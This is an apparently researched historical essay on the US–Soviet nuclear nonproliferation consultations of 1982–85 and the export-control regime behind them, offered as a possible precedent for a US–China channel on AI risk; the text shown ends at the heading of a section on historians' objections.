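# US–Soviet talks on nuclear nonproliferation in the early 1980s, and whether the United States and China could keep a similar channel on AI risk

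## What the two powers were quarrelling about, and what they still agreed on

The US–Soviet consultations on nonproliferation were a series of meetings, held at ambassadorial level from December 1982, on how to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. They took place during one of the most hostile periods of the Cold War, when most other nuclear negotiations between the two governments broke down. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, two nonproliferation specialists, wrote in War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* that US–Soviet cooperation in this field was "largely immune to the political storms swirling around it". If they are right, the consultations may be a precedent for keeping a channel open between the United States and China in the 2020s on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), while the two countries compete over much else, including AI itself.

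### The rules for third states

The two governments were defending a treaty they had drafted together, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which they and the United Kingdom signed on 1 July 1968. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text. A state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Articles I and II bar the nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping others make them, and bar the rest from receiving or building them. Article IV recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy. Under Article VI, all members, including the nuclear powers, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. The members review the treaty every five years.

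The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks whether non-nuclear members are keeping their promise not to build weapons. These members accept the agency's safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the agency tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* lists inspections, remote monitoring and seals among the tools. Inspectors cannot physically stop a state from diverting plutonium, but they can make it more likely that other governments find out in time to react.

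That left exports to states outside the treaty, which had promised nothing. Article III.2 forbids members from supplying any non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, unless safeguards cover the material. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase, so fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle what it covered. Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty must meet three conditions (Zangger Committee, 2026): it may not divert the material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards, and may not re-export the goods to another state outside the treaty that refuses safeguards. These rules are not legally binding, but each government declares that it will apply them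 through its own export law.

Washington and Moscow worked on the list directly with each other. *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (NonProArchive, 2023), a British file from 1973, contains an American summary of technical talks with Soviet representatives on 26 and 27 February, with a further meeting on 1 March. The Soviet side brought its own list of goods it thought should require safeguards, asked for clarification of some items on the committee's list, and proposed additions. The work was dry, as was much of the later cooperation.

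India exposed the weakness of these arrangements in May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. It used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it, with the help of American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, responded by organising a second and more political group of exporters. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), his advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should be in it from the start. France was harder to win over because it had refused to sign the NPT and feared that the group would look like a cartel. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union began meeting in London in April 1975. Their guidelines covered technology as well as goods, whereas the Zangger Committee's list covered only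 goods.

The sharpest dispute in the London group was over whether a supplier should demand safeguards on everything nuclear in the buyer's country ("full-scope" safeguards) or only on the goods in the contract. The United States and the Soviet Union both favoured full-scope safeguards, while two of the main US allies, France and West Germany, opposed them. The Carter administration lobbied for them in 1977. When the IAEA published the group's guidelines in *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), Moscow attached a declaration that safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear activities were "a necessary condition" for effective control.

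### Heavy water for Rajasthan

One shipment of heavy water shows how supplier controls worked and how they could fail. Heavy water is water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, producing plutonium as the fuel burns. The 1978 trigger list covers heavy water for reactors once a country receives more than 200 kilograms of deuterium in twelve months.

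In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India 200 tonnes of heavy water for its second Rajasthan power reactor. Heavy water is about one-fifth deuterium by weight, so the order contained about 40 tonnes of deuterium, roughly 200 times the threshold. American diplomats followed the sale in cables held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Heavy Water Supplied by USSR to India* (1976). In September India told the IAEA that its contract with Moscow required safeguards and that it wished to negotiate them. No safeguards agreement was in place when India reported on 5 November that 40 tonnes of the heavy water had arrived, or when it reported another 15 tonnes on 3 December.

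The US mission in Vienna judged that the deliveries broke both the London guidelines and the policy Moscow had declared in 1974. When the American ambassador raised the matter on 14 December, his Soviet counterpart blamed the IAEA's staff for the delay and promised an agreement within days. Canada's ambassador in Moscow, who had raised the matter with Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, complained of "lies and evasions". On 29 December Washington told its embassy to ask Moscow to send nothing more, put the delivered stock under seal and press India to negotiate. Washington also wanted the agreement to bring lasting safeguards to the first Rajasthan reactor, which held 130 tonnes of American heavy water, because the two reactors would in practice share supplies.

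The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 17 November 1977* (2017) records that India and the IAEA concluded a safeguards agreement on that date and that it remained in operation until its suspension in 2016. It is unclear how far the American complaint hastened the agreement. Washington accused Moscow of breaking a rule that both had accepted, and the Soviet ambassador replied that his government would keep the rule, rather than claiming that Soviet trade with India was none of Washington's business. According to War on the Rocks, Robert Ingersoll, a senior State Department official, had observed at the time of the London initiative that Soviet policy was no laxer than American policy in any area of nuclear exports. The heavy water sale, which an Indian diplomat called a straightforward commercial deal, shows that Soviet practice could fall short of Soviet policy.

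### Restraining others and restraining each other

Nonproliferation here means preventing more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, while arms control means agreements by which the nuclear powers limit their own arsenals. The two put negotiators in quite different positions, though people often confuse them because both concern nuclear weapons and the same ministries handle them.

In arms control, any proposed number changes the balance between the parties. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, by the Soviet diplomat Yuri Nazarkin, gives an example from the 1986 Reykjavik summit. The United States offered to stay in the treaty limiting missile defences for ten years if both countries scrapped all their ballistic missiles by the end of that period but kept their heavy bombers. The Soviet Union's strength lay in land-based missiles, and it had no air bases near the United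 States, whereas American bombers could use bases close to Soviet territory. Applying the same rule to both countries would have left the Soviet Union worse off, and Moscow refused.

A rule about what India or Pakistan may buy does not change the number of warheads that Moscow and Washington aim at each other. It mostly restricts states outside the talks. As nuclear suppliers, the two powers could undercut each other commercially, and common rules were the remedy. In their joint letters of 1978, the London suppliers wrote that safeguards needed to be removed "from the field of commercial competition". Some recipient states complained of "superpower collusion", meaning joint or parallel pressure by the two strongest nuclear powers to keep everyone else from getting the bomb.

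Arms control and nonproliferation overlap. Article VI of the nonproliferation treaty (NPT) covers arms control, which other states could ask for in return for their own restraint. On the day they signed the NPT, the two powers announced that they intended to negotiate on strategic arms, and Nazarkin regards the fulfilment of Article VI as the key issue for the treaty's future. A collapse of arms control could therefore damage nonproliferation even if the two governments never quarrelled about nonproliferation itself, because the other members would have cause to say that the nuclear powers had broken their side of the bargain. The 1980 review conference ended without an agreed final document, largely because of that grievance.

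### The chill

US–Soviet relations began to decline before Ronald Reagan took office. The Soviet Union had already deployed SS-20 missiles against Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 the NATO allies responded by deciding to station 572 new American missiles there from 1983 and to offer negotiations in the meantime. About two weeks later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Moscow installed Babrak Karmal as its leader. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the treaty limiting strategic arms that he had signed six months earlier, and kept American athletes out of the 1980 Moscow Olympics.

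On 13 December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law to crush the independent trade union Solidarity. Reagan held Moscow responsible and announced sanctions against the Soviet Union itself before the end of the month. Leonid Brezhnev, who had led the Soviet Union since 1964, died on 10 November 1982, a month before the first of the ambassadorial consultations. His successor, Yuri Andropov, held power until February 1984, and Konstantin Chernenko until March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took over; the U.S. State Department's *Persons*, a guide to the officials of the period, gives the dates. The consultations continued through these changes, so stable leadership in Moscow does not explain why they lasted.

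Relations were at their worst in 1983. On 8 March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on 23 March he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for defences against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders feared that these defences would protect the United States from retaliation after an American first strike. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The first of the new American missiles reached Western Europe in November, and the Soviet delegations left the Geneva arms talks. In 1984 Moscow boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, and relations slowly improved after that.

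Arms control talks largely stopped in this period, but nonproliferation talks continued, despite Nazarkin's recollection that "all the talks stopped". The quarrels he lists help to explain the difference, since hardly any concerned the spread of nuclear weapons to third states. Afghanistan was harder to separate from that issue, because Washington had been trying to stop neighbouring Pakistan's nuclear programme but also needed Pakistan as a base of support for the resistance to Soviet troops.

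### Insulation and linkage

Linkage means making cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. Carter's Olympic boycott linked sport to Afghanistan, two otherwise unrelated subjects. The subjects can also be closely related. For several years the Soviet Union refused to conclude a treaty reducing strategic arms unless the United States pledged not to withdraw from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Nazarkin thought it absurd to negotiate one treaty about not leaving another. In February 1986 he proposed a looser link, in which Moscow would state that it would leave the new treaty if Washington violated the old one. His government adopted this approach in September 1989, and the two sides signed the arms treaty in July 1991. When the United States abandoned the missile-defence treaty in 2002, Moscow did not use its right to leave the arms treaty. Linkage can thus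 prevent any agreement or be little more than a warning, so when a government announces that "everything is connected", it matters which kind of linkage it means.

Insulation is the degree to which a diplomatic channel keeps meeting, and keeps its agenda, when the wider relationship worsens. Three questions make it something that one can look up:

- Did the meetings continue?
- Did the agenda stay intact?
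- Did either side make its attendance depend on other quarrels?

We can answer the first question from the dates of meetings, the second from agendas and reports of what the delegates discussed, and the third from instructions to delegations and diplomatic cables.

The London suppliers stopped meeting in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* confirms that they did not meet regularly again until 1991, though the guidelines stayed in place. The group stopped because of its own disagreements, including one over full-scope safeguards, not because of the Cold War. Its meetings ended more than a year before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Talks can also continue after they have lost their substance. By Nazarkin's account, the US–Soviet working group on missile defence of 1989–1991 had about twenty American delegates and three Soviet ones, and each session repeated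 the last.

The Zangger Committee did better while relations were tense. In February 1984, three months after the missiles arrived in Europe, its members added detail to the trigger list on gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In August 1985 they did the same for plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. The committee makes such changes by consensus, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union can have blocked them. This is good evidence on the first two questions for one technical body with many members. It is weaker evidence about bilateral talks, which either government could have ended by not attending.

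## The talks themselves: dates, people and agenda

The bilateral consultations left a thinner public record than the Zangger Committee did, so reconstructing them depends on a few diplomatic cables and press reports. Two secret American cables are the best evidence of how the series began. Alexander Haig, Ronald Reagan's first secretary of state, sent one to the embassy in Moscow on 5 December 1981, and his successor, George Shultz, sent the other on 28 October 1982. Both are in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* folder on the Soviet Union, from the files of Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff. The archive released them in 2008. Because they are instructions to an ambassador, they are better evidence of what Washington wanted from the talks than of what Moscow agreed to.

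### Haig's cable of December 1981

Haig began by telling the embassy that the United States had "a certain commonality of interest" with the Soviet Union on nonproliferation. He wrote that American officials had regularly consulted their Soviet counterparts in Moscow and at the IAEA in Vienna. The latest consultations he mentioned took place in February 1981, alongside a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency's work. The Soviet delegates had brought detailed proposals for getting more states to join the NPT, keeping adequate controls on nuclear goods sold to non-nuclear-weapon states, and strengthening the IAEA.

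The Soviet delegates did not get a detailed answer, and Soviet officials later criticised Washington for being slow. Haig partly conceded the point, writing that the United States had replied to the February suggestions "but not in detail". Ten months after the suggestions were made, Haig wanted Ambassador Arthur Hartman to raise the subject with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and to stress its political as well as its technical importance. He hoped this would lead to technical talks alongside the next Board meeting, in February 1982. Those talks would cover strengthening the NPT, tightening export controls and improving the trigger list.

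At this stage Moscow was pressing for more cooperation and Washington was late in responding. Haig's private opinion of Soviet policy was also quite favourable. Writing to his own embassy, where he had no need to flatter anyone, he described the Soviets as "for the most part strong supporters of nuclear supply restraint". They had rejected developing countries' demands for the free transfer of nuclear technology and supported better IAEA inspections. They had also resisted attempts to shift more of the agency's effort from safeguards to technical aid, and had wanted its director general to be a neutral European who would not give way too easily to developing countries.

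Moscow wanted to reconvene the London suppliers' group and expand its guidelines. The United States and the other main Western suppliers opposed a formal revival because they expected developing countries to accuse them of discrimination. Hartman was to explain this to Gromyko and propose instead that suppliers exercise restraint, especially in exports to areas of tension, and agree on longer lists of controlled goods. With the London group dormant, a bilateral meeting was one of the few places where American and Soviet officials could discuss such lists. The following year, Shultz proposed two working groups, one of them on export controls.

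Hartman's instructions also covered the IAEA. Washington worried that political disputes, such as recent efforts to suspend Israel, would make the agency less effective. It also thought the safeguards system needed better staffing and organisation, and it invited Soviet ideas on how to strengthen and extend it. The instructions discussed particular countries, including Libya and Cuba, and gave Hartman an answer in case Gromyko raised Israel, South Africa or Pakistan.

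Eight days after Haig sent the cable, the Polish government imposed martial law.

### The agenda that Shultz proposed

By the autumn of 1982 Hartman had sent Washington his own ideas for a meeting. He suggested covering a large number of topics, with some in full session and others in working groups. Shultz liked the plan. On 28 October he told Hartman that Washington was "now prepared" to arrange consultations, and asked him to propose a meeting there on 14–16 December. The State Department expected to need two days and kept the third in reserve. Hartman was to give the Soviets this agenda and ask for their comments:

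- **Opening session:** a review of each government's nonproliferation policy, followed by a "reassessment" of the IAEA, a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material.
- **Working group on multilateral issues:** improvements in safeguards, the two powers' voluntary offers to accept inspections, international plutonium storage, and the IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply.
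- **Working group on export controls:** general policy, clarification of items on the Zangger Committee's trigger list, and controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.
- **Closing session:** a summary, the areas of agreement and disagreement, and a decision on a future meeting.

The working groups were to meet at the same time, on the first afternoon and the second morning.

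Some non-nuclear-weapon states resented having to accept safeguards when the nuclear powers did not. The nuclear powers could answer this complaint by making voluntary offers to let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian facilities. Shultz wanted to discuss the results of the American offer and Soviet plans for carrying out the USSR's. This was one of the few agenda items that concerned nuclear plants in the two countries themselves, and it did not cover their weapons programmes.

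The two governments could not settle several other agenda items between themselves, but they could compare positions before meeting with other states. Under the plutonium storage scheme, countries would deposit surplus plutonium in the IAEA's custody. The supply committee brought together nuclear exporters and their customers, who wanted assurance that suppliers would not cut them off. The physical protection convention set rules for guarding nuclear material, particularly when it crossed borders.

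The work on the trigger list was closer to what American and Soviet technical experts had been doing in 1973. The Zangger Committee made its additions on gas centrifuges in the same month as the third round of consultations. The bilateral talks may have contributed, since clarifying the committee's list had been on Shultz's agenda. But other suppliers also worked on the list, and the timing alone is not enough to show that the talks produced the change.

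Shultz's draft did not cover missiles or the size of either arsenal. It also named no third country, although Haig's instructions had named several. Shultz reserved the right to add items, and individual countries did come up later. Before the 1984 Moscow round, for instance, an American official expected the delegations to discuss Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

We have less evidence of what the Soviet side wanted to discuss, but a 1985 chapter by Sergey Kislyak, then a second secretary with the Soviet mission to the United Nations, gives some idea. William Potter, who co-edited the book, summarised the chapter in a 2008 essay for the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute. Kislyak stressed stronger IAEA safeguards, including full-scope safeguards, along with strict export rules and the physical protection convention. All three subjects overlap with the American agenda. He also praised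 the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which had no counterpart on Shultz's list. The chapter is a public statement of Soviet policy, so it doesn't show what the delegates said in private, but it suggests that Shultz had chosen subjects Moscow was willing to discuss.

Brezhnev died less than two weeks after Shultz sent the cable, but the first round still took place in December. The Soviet government therefore either kept to an arrangement made before his death or agreed to one soon afterward.

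### Five rounds in 28 months

We can number the meetings from two press reports. *U.S.-Russia for N-talks* (1984) is an Associated Press dispatch written shortly before the fourth meeting and published in the New Zealand newspaper Press. It dates the series from December 1982 and mentions a three-day session in Vienna in February 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Talks End on Successful Note* reported the end of the fifth round, in Helsinki in April 1985.

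| Round | Date | Place | Heads of delegation | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 1982 (Shultz proposed 14–16 December) | Washington, as proposed | Richard Kennedy, as proposed; Soviet head not named | Andropov had succeeded Brezhnev in November |
| 2 | Between December 1982 and February 1984 | Not reported | Not reported | Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, and the first new US missiles reached Western Europe |
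| 3 | February 1984, three days | Vienna | Not reported | The Soviet delegations had left the Geneva arms talks in November; Chernenko succeeded Andropov |
| 4 | From 28 November 1984 | Moscow | Kennedy; Soviet head not named | Other nuclear negotiations had been in suspension for about a year |
| 5 | April 1985, four days | Helsinki | Kennedy and Andranik Petrosyants | Gorbachev had taken power, and arms talks had resumed in Geneva, in March |
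| Later rounds | Until the late 1980s, according to Potter | Not given | Not given | Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, and relations slowly improved |

The five rounds took place over about 28 months, so they were seven months apart on average, slightly longer than the six months Potter gives. About nine months passed between Vienna and Moscow, but fewer than five between Moscow and Helsinki, probably because the NPT review conference was due in September 1985. Kennedy told reporters in Helsinki that the two sides wanted to "harmonize if possible" their positions before the conference.

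The Vienna and Moscow rounds are the strongest evidence in this list that the nonproliferation talks were insulated from the arms control dispute. Both took place after the Soviet delegations left the Geneva arms talks and before those talks resumed. An administration official told the Associated Press that, apart from the Moscow meeting, there were no plans for high-level contacts on arms control. Reagan had ruled out any concession to bring the Soviets back to the arms talks, yet an American delegation was about to go to Moscow to discuss nuclear exports and other countries' reactors.

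The missing date of the second round matters because 1983 was the worst year. If the meeting took place in the spring or early summer, it came before the airliner disaster and the arrival of the missiles, and the consultations may have paused until the following February. A meeting in the last four months of the year would show that the consultations continued through the worst of the crisis. The seven-month average is a poor guide to a single date, but it would put the second round in about July. According to his cable, Shultz planned to send someone from the State Department's Soviet desk with the American experts to "any subsequent meeting in Moscow", so Washington may have expected the Soviets to host next.

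The talks also seem to have become more regular after the first meeting. Shultz's agenda left the question of another meeting to the closing session. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the two powers had agreed in 1982 to consult each other regularly. If so, the agreement probably came from the Washington round or the exchanges that led up to it.

Kennedy told reporters that the Helsinki talks were businesslike and successful, but he had led one of the delegations, so his account is not strong evidence that they achieved much. The consultations were not secret. Washington announced the Moscow round about three weeks in advance, in the week of Reagan's re-election, and Kennedy gave a press conference after Helsinki. Neither government seems to have thought that being seen to meet would weaken its position in their wider dispute.

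### Kennedy and Petrosyants

By 1984 Kennedy was an ambassador-at-large, Shultz's special assistant on nonproliferation and nuclear energy, and the American representative at the IAEA, so he could raise a matter with the Soviets at a bilateral meeting and follow it up in Vienna himself. He was new to the role when the talks began. Shultz noted that Kennedy's confirmation hearing was set for 7 December 1982, one week before the proposed opening of the talks.

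Andranik Petrosyants, whose name the Los Angeles Times spelled "Petroshans", headed the Soviet state committee for atomic energy, which was concerned with civilian nuclear power. Kennedy was a diplomat who reported to the secretary of state, so the title "ambassadorial" describes the American side of these meetings better than the Soviet side. Petrosyants's position may have suited an agenda full of reactor equipment and inspections. He also came from an atomic energy establishment that had its own interest in how other countries used Soviet nuclear technology.

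The press reports confirm Petrosyants as head of the Soviet delegation only for the Helsinki meeting. He may have led the earlier delegations too, but one meeting is not enough to establish that. Kennedy's role is better documented, since he appears in Shultz's plan for the first round and in the reports on the fourth and fifth.

Shultz agreed with Hartman that the embassy in Moscow should be involved in the talks, and suggested that one of its officers, Mike Joyce, attend the Washington meeting. The talks had their own agenda, but this would bring in diplomats who dealt with the whole US–Soviet relationship alongside the nuclear specialists.

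Hartman does not seem to have expected the consultations to change much beyond nonproliferation. On 25 January 1983, about six weeks after the first round, he sent Shultz a long cable (in the Reagan Library's *Diplomatic* folder) on how to improve relations with Moscow. He called arms control "the only currently available catalyst" for a general improvement and argued for a more flexible American position on missiles in Europe. He did not mention the nonproliferation consultations, which he had just helped to arrange.

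### What met between 1979 and 1982

Potter and the press reports disagree about when the consultations began. Potter wrote in his PIR Center essay that bilateral consultations took place "every six months at an ambassadorial level" between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and that US–Soviet cooperation persisted after the invasion of Afghanistan. The press reports of 1984 and 1985 describe a series that began in 1982. If the meetings had been held twice a year since the mid-1970s, Helsinki would have been roughly the twentieth, not the fifth.

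Haig's cable supports part of each account. He confirmed that regular consultations had taken place before 1981, as Potter says. He also recorded a bilateral meeting in February 1981, fourteen months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, so contact had not ended with the invasion. But the cable is hard to reconcile with a meeting every six months. If American and Soviet ambassadors had met again in the summer of 1981, the Soviets could have received their detailed answer then, and Haig would presumably have mentioned the meeting. Instead he referred back to February and addressed a complaint that Washington had been slow.

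Shultz's cable also reads like the start of a new series. He wrote of "arranging" consultations, proposed a format from scratch and left open whether there would be another meeting. He would hardly have needed to do all this if the series were already well established.

The most likely explanation is that the two sources cover different sets of meetings. American and Soviet officials had met on nonproliferation since the 1970s, in Moscow and alongside IAEA meetings, but these contacts became irregular after 1979. In December 1982 the two governments began a new series of separate meetings, with a full agenda and a senior official leading the American delegation. The press counted only the new series. Potter, looking back from 2008, described the old contacts and the new meetings together, and left out the years when contacts were irregular. Other histories of the subject can hide the lapse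 in the same way. Orlov and Semenov (2021), in *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*, put the whole period from 1966 to 1991 under one heading, "Superpower Cooperation", which makes a lapse of a year or two easy to miss.

Afghanistan cannot be the whole reason the contacts became so thin, given the meeting in February 1981. The Carter administration restricted social contact with Soviet officials after the invasion, and the Reagan administration kept the restrictions. American officials above the rank of deputy assistant secretary were not supposed to attend social events at the Soviet embassy or its associated offices. In January 1983 two under secretaries, from the Agriculture and Commerce departments, went to a New Year's party at the Soviet trade representative's office, and the White House reminded the entire cabinet of the policy. A few weeks before that party, Kennedy's delegation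 had been due to spend two or three days with the Soviets. The rule thus discouraged socialising without stopping official business. It was in force before and after December 1982, so it cannot explain why formal talks began then.

The atmosphere was certainly poor. Anatoly Torkunov, first secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington in the 1980s, recalled in a preface to Orlov and Semenov's book that scholars and congressional aides he knew left their office doors open when he visited, so that their secretaries could see and hear the conversation. But he remembered official contacts on nonproliferation as substantive and professional. He was writing decades later for a book that argued for renewed cooperation, and may have remembered the contacts as better than they were.

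The change of administration explains 1981 better. Reagan had been in office only a few weeks when the Soviets presented their proposals. Haig described a reply without details, as one would expect from a government that had not yet settled its policy. Even in October 1982, Shultz's agenda described the American policy on reprocessing and plutonium as "new", and Kennedy was still awaiting his confirmation hearing. His remark that Washington was "now prepared" to approach the Soviets also suggests that the Americans were at least partly responsible for the delay.

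Martial law in Poland is the best candidate explanation for any delay in the first half of 1982. Haig had planned technical talks on nonproliferation for February. That same month, the White House prepared talking points for a meeting between William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Clark was to say that Washington had been ready to begin strategic arms talks in the spring, but that martial law had destroyed the necessary trust. This linkage was explicit but selective, because the Geneva talks on missiles in Europe continued. The documents cited here do not show whether the February nonproliferation talks took place. If they did, Washington was already keeping the subject separate from the dispute over Poland. If Washington cancelled them, it had changed its mind by the consultations of December 1982.

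The dispute over Israel at the IAEA came too late to explain the gap. In September 1982 the agency's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and Washington began to reassess its participation in the agency. About a month later, Shultz proposed the December consultations and put the IAEA reassessment on the agenda. The dispute may well have given Washington another reason to talk, since Haig had already identified Moscow as an ally against political disputes in the agency. It might also have made an IAEA meeting a less convenient place for the talks.

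This evidence suggests that there were few meetings in this period more because a new American administration was slow to prepare, and possibly because of the later sanctions over Poland, than because of any Soviet refusal to meet. The formal series began only after the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, so it cannot show that such a series would have survived either event. The evidence that the talks were insulated from the wider relationship comes mainly from 1983–85, when the meetings continued through a second and sharper decline in relations.

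### Missing records

The archive has withheld a one-page cable, dated 14 August 1982, that may bear on the gap. It was in the same folder as Haig's and Shultz's cables, and in 2011 reviewers refused to release it, citing national security. The list of withdrawn documents does not give its subject. Its date falls between those of the two nonproliferation cables, but the folder also contains papers on bombers, missiles and nuclear testing, so it may have nothing to do with the consultations.

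The telegrams that Haig and Shultz cited would help more. Haig cited one from Vienna and two from Moscow when he described the Soviet proposals and the later complaint, and Shultz cited two from Moscow, one of which had prompted him to go ahead. These would show more exactly what the Soviets asked for in 1981 and what Hartman knew of their wishes when he suggested the agenda. The Soviet reply to Shultz's proposal and each side's notes from the five rounds would be even more useful, because they would show how much of the American agenda the delegates discussed.

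The missing dates may be in the State Department's published documents. The Office of the Historian's index to its volume on US–Soviet relations from January 1983 to March 1985 lists sixteen documents under nuclear nonproliferation, and the index to the following volume, which runs to October 1986, lists seven. These entries show that nonproliferation kept coming up in the two governments' dealings during the years of the meetings. The counts don't measure how important the consultations were, because an entry may refer to a whole discussion or to a single sentence in a meeting about something else.

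It is unclear when the second round took place or when the series ended. Potter says the consultations continued until the late 1980s but gives no dates for the later meetings. By then the two governments were also negotiating on arms again, so we would learn less from the later rounds than from those in Vienna and Moscow about how well the talks were insulated from the wider relationship.

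## The view that a common interest protected the talks

The simplest explanation for why the Vienna and Moscow rounds of 1984 went ahead is that both governments stood to lose if another country built a nuclear weapon. A new nuclear power might start a war that drew them in, and its neighbours might want weapons of their own. These dangers did not shrink when a Soviet fighter shot down an airliner or when American missiles arrived in Western Europe. If either government had cancelled the consultations to punish the other, it would also have harmed its own interests.

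Two people close to the subject give this explanation in their prefaces to Orlov and Semenov's book. Torkunov, the former Soviet embassy official, writes that the two countries' interests in preventing proliferation "fully overlapped". Potter thinks the history shows what the leading nuclear powers can do together "when their interests objectively coincide".

A common interest alone doesn't explain why the nonproliferation talks continued, because any two enemies have some interests in common. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a nuclear war with each other, which surely mattered more to them than Argentina's reactors, but the Soviet delegations still left the Geneva arms talks in 1983. To explain why the nonproliferation talks fared better, one has to show that both sides needed nonproliferation about equally and that each needed the other's help to achieve it.

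### Why rivals would enforce the same rule

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman tried to show both in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Journal of Politics, 2015). They built a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically what each government would choose given what it expects the others to choose, and compared it with archival documents and a data set. Maddux and Macdonald discuss the article with three other scholars in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), for the diplomatic history network H-Diplo.

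Historians had usually explained the NPT in one of two ways. On the "grand bargain" view, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. On the "cartel" view, the two superpowers forced an unequal rule on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argued that neither arrangement would have worked alone. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and joined willingly, but some wanted the bomb regardless. If those few had succeeded, others would have had less reason to abstain, so they had to be stopped, and the superpowers could coerce a handful of states but not dozens.

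Maddux and Macdonald both give two reasons why the two powers had to enforce nonproliferation together. They could share the burden of enforcement, and each could avoid being exploited by the other. If Washington alone had pressed its allies to stay non-nuclear, it would have spent money and lost goodwill, while Moscow remained free to arm a favoured client or sell reactors to the countries Washington had turned away. Moscow faced the same risk. Each therefore had a reason to restrain its own side only as long as it believed the other was doing the same.

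The article calls the arrangement "collusion" rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and left certain other states worse off.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not hold this view at first. According to the article, each saw advantages in "selective proliferation to certain of their clients" until well into the 1960s. The United States helped Britain with its weapons, and the Soviet Union helped China with its nuclear programme until the two fell out at the end of the 1950s. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, when it was already openly hostile to Moscow. Coe and Vaynman concluded that both superpowers had learned from their own camps that an ally with its own bomb depends less on its patron for protection and so has less reason to do what the patron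 wants.

The most useful part of the theory for understanding the consultations is its claim that a superpower loses influence over an ally that acquires nuclear weapons. If the only danger to each superpower had been nuclear weapons held by the other's allies, each might have been content to leave its own allies for the other to worry about. But the United States would have lost influence over a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the Soviet Union over a nuclear-armed Romania, even if the new weapons had been aimed at the rival superpower and regardless of how well Reagan and Andropov were getting on.

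### The data and the bad years

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman collected the superpowers' reactions to states that failed to join the NPT or comply with it. They found that these reactions fitted their predictions and inferred that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, the least convinced reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, accepted that the article contained abundant evidence of collusion. The superpowers responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty, and avoided giving would-be nuclear powers "assistance, reassurance, or any support".

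However, the data cover how the superpowers treated other countries, not how often American and Soviet officials met. If Washington pressed Taiwan to stop a suspicious project, this would count as enforcement whether or not anyone had mentioned it to Moscow. The findings are therefore good evidence that both powers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They do not by themselves show that this common interest kept the consultations going, and the article did not set out to show that.

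The harm from a new nuclear state stays about the same when superpower relations worsen, but the fear of being cheated grows. In a year like 1983, American officials would have more readily believed that Moscow was quietly relaxing its export rules, and Soviet officials would have suspected Washington of the same. Regular meetings where each side could ask about the other's sales would therefore have been more useful than in a friendly year. On this reasoning, the two governments should have kept meeting while relations were poor and spent the time on exports, safeguards and states outside the treaty. They did keep meeting in 1984, and the agenda Shultz had proposed two years earlier was largely about those subjects.

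The theory fits the years before December 1982 less well. The common interest was presumably as strong in the summer of 1981 as in the winter of 1984, yet the two sides had little contact in the earlier period, so the interest cannot by itself explain why meetings were rare in one year and regular in another. It also didn't strictly require meetings, since each superpower could have policed its own clients and watched the other's behaviour through its embassies and intelligence services. The theory implies that either side would be unlikely to want to end a useful channel, but it does little to explain when they would make the effort to open one.

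### The historians' objections

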